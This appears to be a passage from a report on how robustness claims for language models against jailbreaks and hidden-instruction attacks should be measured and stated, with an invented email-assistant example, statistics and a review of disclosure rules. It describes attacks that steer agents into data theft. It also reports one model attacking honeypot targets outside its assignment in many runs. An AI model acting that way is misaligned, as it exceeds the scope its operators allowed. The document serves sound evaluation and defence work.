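Attacks succeeded 32% of the time on Opus and 49% on Gemini, averaged over both scenarios. That average would lead someone who mainly needs to protect passwords to choose the wrong model. The choice of which prompts to test can also distort an average. Beyer and colleagues list papers that tested only 40 to 159 prompts from larger collections, and note that many papers explain their selection poorly or not at all.

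Earlier exposure of the test items affects both a model's score and comparisons with other models. As a useful precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. But the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' lower scores. After SecureBio reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same benchmark. Like any regression test, this confirms the repair but is weaker evidence about other dangerous requests.

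### Side costs and expiry

A system can resist attacks by refusing too many requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its programming tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refuses more harmless ones. A claim that reported only the improvement would suggest that the change had no downside. Beyer and colleagues point out that wrongful refusals are cheap to measure because each harmless request needs only one reply, so even testers with little money can use large samples.

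Results also go out of date. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra's successors. OpenAI found that these models were worse at resisting jailbreaks, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. A robustness claim about GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong for its successor less than three months later. Even if the system stays the same, new attack methods can make a claim obsolete, and an adversary who waits for certification can do so immediately, as Singh's theorem shows. A claim needs an expiry date and a list of events that require a new test before then.

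### The claim rewritten

Here is "the model resisted 99% of attacks" as a full claim about an email assistant. The product and all the numbers are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Property and failure criterion | The assistant never sends mailbox contents to an address the user has not approved. Any such message is a failure, even if it only paraphrases the contents. |
| System and safeguards | Larch 3.1, build of October 5, 2026, with text filter 7 and approval prompts on, using a standard account |
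| Optimizer and goal | An outsider who wants the contents of one particular mailbox |
| Knowledge and access | Knows the filter's design and sees the assistant's replies and actions, but has no access to weights or filter scores |
| Iteration budget | 200 attempts per case, with memory of all earlier attempts in that case, at about 30 cents each |
| Search methods and effort | Two AI search agents with a month to adapt to the filter. With all safeguards off, they broke 88% of cases. |
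| Stopping rule | First success or 200 attempts. The testers fixed the number of cases in advance and dropped none. |
| Scorer and audit | A program reads the mail server's log. People read every attempt in 30 unbroken cases and found no missed success. |
| Cases covered | 400 cases, drawn at random from 9,000 involving English email, with no images or other languages |
| Earlier exposure | The developer has never seen the cases or any result from this pool |
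| Result | See the curve below |
| Side costs | Wrongly blocked 42 of 2,000 ordinary tasks, compared with 12 of 2,000 without safeguards |
| Expiry and retest triggers | April 30, 2027, or any change to the model, filter or tools, or a report of a new attack that works |

| Attempts per case | Cases broken | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 0.4–2.5% |
| 10 | 18 of 400 | 4.5% | 2.9–7.0% |
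| 50 | 40 of 400 | 10.0% | 7.4–13.3% |
| 200 | 62 of 400 | 15.5% | 12.3–19.4% |

The original 99% was the result after one attempt. An attacker willing to spend up to $60 per case succeeds about 15% of the time, and the success rate is still rising at $60.

The audit leaves more uncertainty than the intervals show. The testers found no missed successes in the 30 cases they audited, but up to about one in ten of the 338 unbroken cases could still contain one, which would raise the final rate from 15.5% to about 24%. They had to audit whole cases rather than individual attempts. If they had read 300 attempts and found no missed successes, up to 1% of all attempts could still be missed successes, and with 200 attempts per case, this could affect most of the cases.

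### No failures in *n* trials

The limit of one in ten comes from the rule of three, which applies when a test finds no failures at all. Suppose a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance that *n* trials produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

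p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

A reported zero means little without the number of trials. On the hardest problems in ExploitGym, OpenAI planted flags outside the assigned targets to see whether models would attack them. Sol mounted substantial attacks on these honeypots in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. Zero attacks in 60 independent runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as 5%, while zero in 3,000 would lower that limit to 0.1%. The trials must also be independent. With 300 prompts from only 20 templates, the upper limit may be closer to 14% than to 1%.

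The rule covers only future trials drawn the same way as the tested ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a model fail. A test with 300 random inputs has a 97% chance of finding no failure, and the resulting 1% upper limit on the failure rate is correct for random inputs. But an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can send it every time. More random trials would lower the limit on how common such inputs are, but they wouldn't measure how hard those inputs are to find by deliberate search.

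A tester can apply the rule to adaptive attackers by counting each whole campaign as one trial. If 12 independent campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is about 22%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 campaigns, all of them failures. Even then, the limit covers only campaigns of the same kind, so it would not apply to a stronger attack agent released a month later.

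Some defenses allow a claim that depends less on the choice of attacks. Alpay and Alpay contrast defenses that ask a model to ignore untrusted text with those that remove the text before the model reads it or block the forbidden action afterward. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the dangerous text reaches the model, *δ* the chance that the model proposes the forbidden action without having seen the text, and *r* the share of proposed forbidden actions that the final check misses. The chance that a forbidden action takes place is then at most

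r · (q + (1 − q)·δ)

If *q* is 2%, *δ* is 0.1% and *r* is 5%, the limit is about 0.1%, even if the model obeys every hidden instruction it reads. An attacker may still raise *q* by disguising the text or *r* by disguising the action, so testers have to attack the filter and the final check too. The claim depends on the testers' skill unless the design makes one of these routes impossible, for example by giving the agent no way to send email.

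### Current reports and rules

The table compares two tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra with the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which language models attacked one another.

| Field | Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks | Astra, hidden instructions (Gray Swan) | Battles between language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure criterion | Help that could meaningfully facilitate harm | Harmful actions such as data theft or unauthorized payments | A programmed check for each scenario |
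| System | The model without production safeguards | A version with safeguards on | Named models with common software and no real tools |
| Attacker's knowledge | The model's replies | Not described | Earlier attempts, replies and the scorer's feedback |
| Budget | A curve over the number of attempts | 1, 10 and 15 attempts | A curve up to 15 rounds |
| Search effort | Automated attackers based on internal red-teaming, cost not given | 1,810 existing attacks | Three attacker models, with an estimate of tokens used |
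| Scorer audit | Not described | Not described | Results under alternative criteria |
| Earlier exposure | OpenAI did not train on these attackers | Attacks from April 2026 or earlier | Scenarios separate from the development set |
| Side costs | A separate test of wrongful refusals | Not described | Measured only in the related competition |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |

OpenAI's curve for multi-turn jailbreaks is close to what a full claim needs, because a model counts as successful at a given budget only if it resists every attempt. The Gray Swan test also reports several budgets, but its attacks predate Astra's release by months, so their creators could not have tailored them to the released model. The 8.5% figure therefore probably underestimates what an adaptive attacker could achieve in 15 attempts.

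The two tests of Astra were also run on different systems. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public product, and it warns that these tests measure only one layer of protection. Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on. A claim about "Astra" that combined the two results would describe a system that nobody tested.

Anthropic highlights that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark for hidden instructions. This ranking helps a customer choose between models, but a customer deciding whether any of them is safe enough to use with a mailbox needs the rate itself and the attack budget used to measure it.

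Official guidance covers the attacker and the process better than the numbers to report. In its 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, collect evidence that they are sufficient, and plan for reassessment after release. These steps correspond to the property, the system, the attacker and the retest triggers. In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For tests of agent hijacking, CAISI, which is part of NIST, recommends making repeated attempts and reporting results separately for each kind of harmful task.

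The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to report to the EU's AI Office on models that pose systemic risks, to test whether people could get around the safeguards, and to match the effort of their tests to what realistic misusers could do. They also agree to update the reports when circumstances change. None of these documents sets a number of attempts that every developer must test, so two companies can both follow them and publish results that are impossible to compare.

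### Objections to detailed claims

Detailed claims cost more because testers need larger budgets, people to audit the scorer, and new tests whenever the system changes. A large company can afford these more easily than a university group. However, most of the fields record decisions the testers have already made, such as the stopping rule and which safeguards were on. The curve can also be produced without extra runs, as Jain and colleagues did when they calculated the results for shorter budgets from the same battles they had run for up to 15 rounds. At Anthropic's regular prices for Fable 5.2, the roughly 110 million tokens behind those battles would cost between $880 and $4,400. Human attackers and auditors cost much more, so it makes sense to require them only where a failure could do serious harm.

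Detailed claims could also help attackers. A list of the cases where the system failed would show them where to start, and a successful attack often works again on the same system. But a claim can state the kind of search and its budget without including a single working input. The rest can follow in stages. The developer gets the full transcripts immediately, regulators and independent evaluators get them under confidentiality, and the public gets a summary at once and further details after the repair. SecureBio followed a similar sequence in its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. It gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, received an updated version on November 6, and published its account on December 2, after the release. Under staged disclosure, a developer could delay the repair to postpone bad publicity. A fixed publication deadline would limit this, as it does for ordinary software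 flaws.

Another objection is that claims based on different attackers and cases would no longer be comparable. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their own results across defenses, because they attacked each defense under the conditions of its original paper. OpenAI likewise advises against comparing scores across system cards, because its graders, data and policies change. A standard minimum budget would restore some comparability. Each developer could, for instance, report results after 1, 15 and 100 attempts per case, using the same attack agent, feedback and rotating set of cases, and then add the result of an attack designed for its own system. Developers would tune their systems to the standard agent, as they have done with earlier standard attacks, so the minimum should not become a pass mark. A large gap between a system's standard and tailored results would suggest such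 tuning.

Finally, an interval such as 12.3–19.4% can make a result look more certain than it is. It accounts for the luck of drawing 400 cases but not for the chance that a better attacker exists. The claim should say what the interval covers, but it should still include the numbers, since omitting them would not reduce the threat from an unknown attacker. Readers should treat the measured success rate as a rough minimum, because anyone with the same access and budget could use the tested attack, and some people will find a better one. Evaluators could get some idea of how much better by keeping old claims on record and retesting the same systems with newer attackers. They could then set expiry dates based on how far success rates usually rise within six months or a year.
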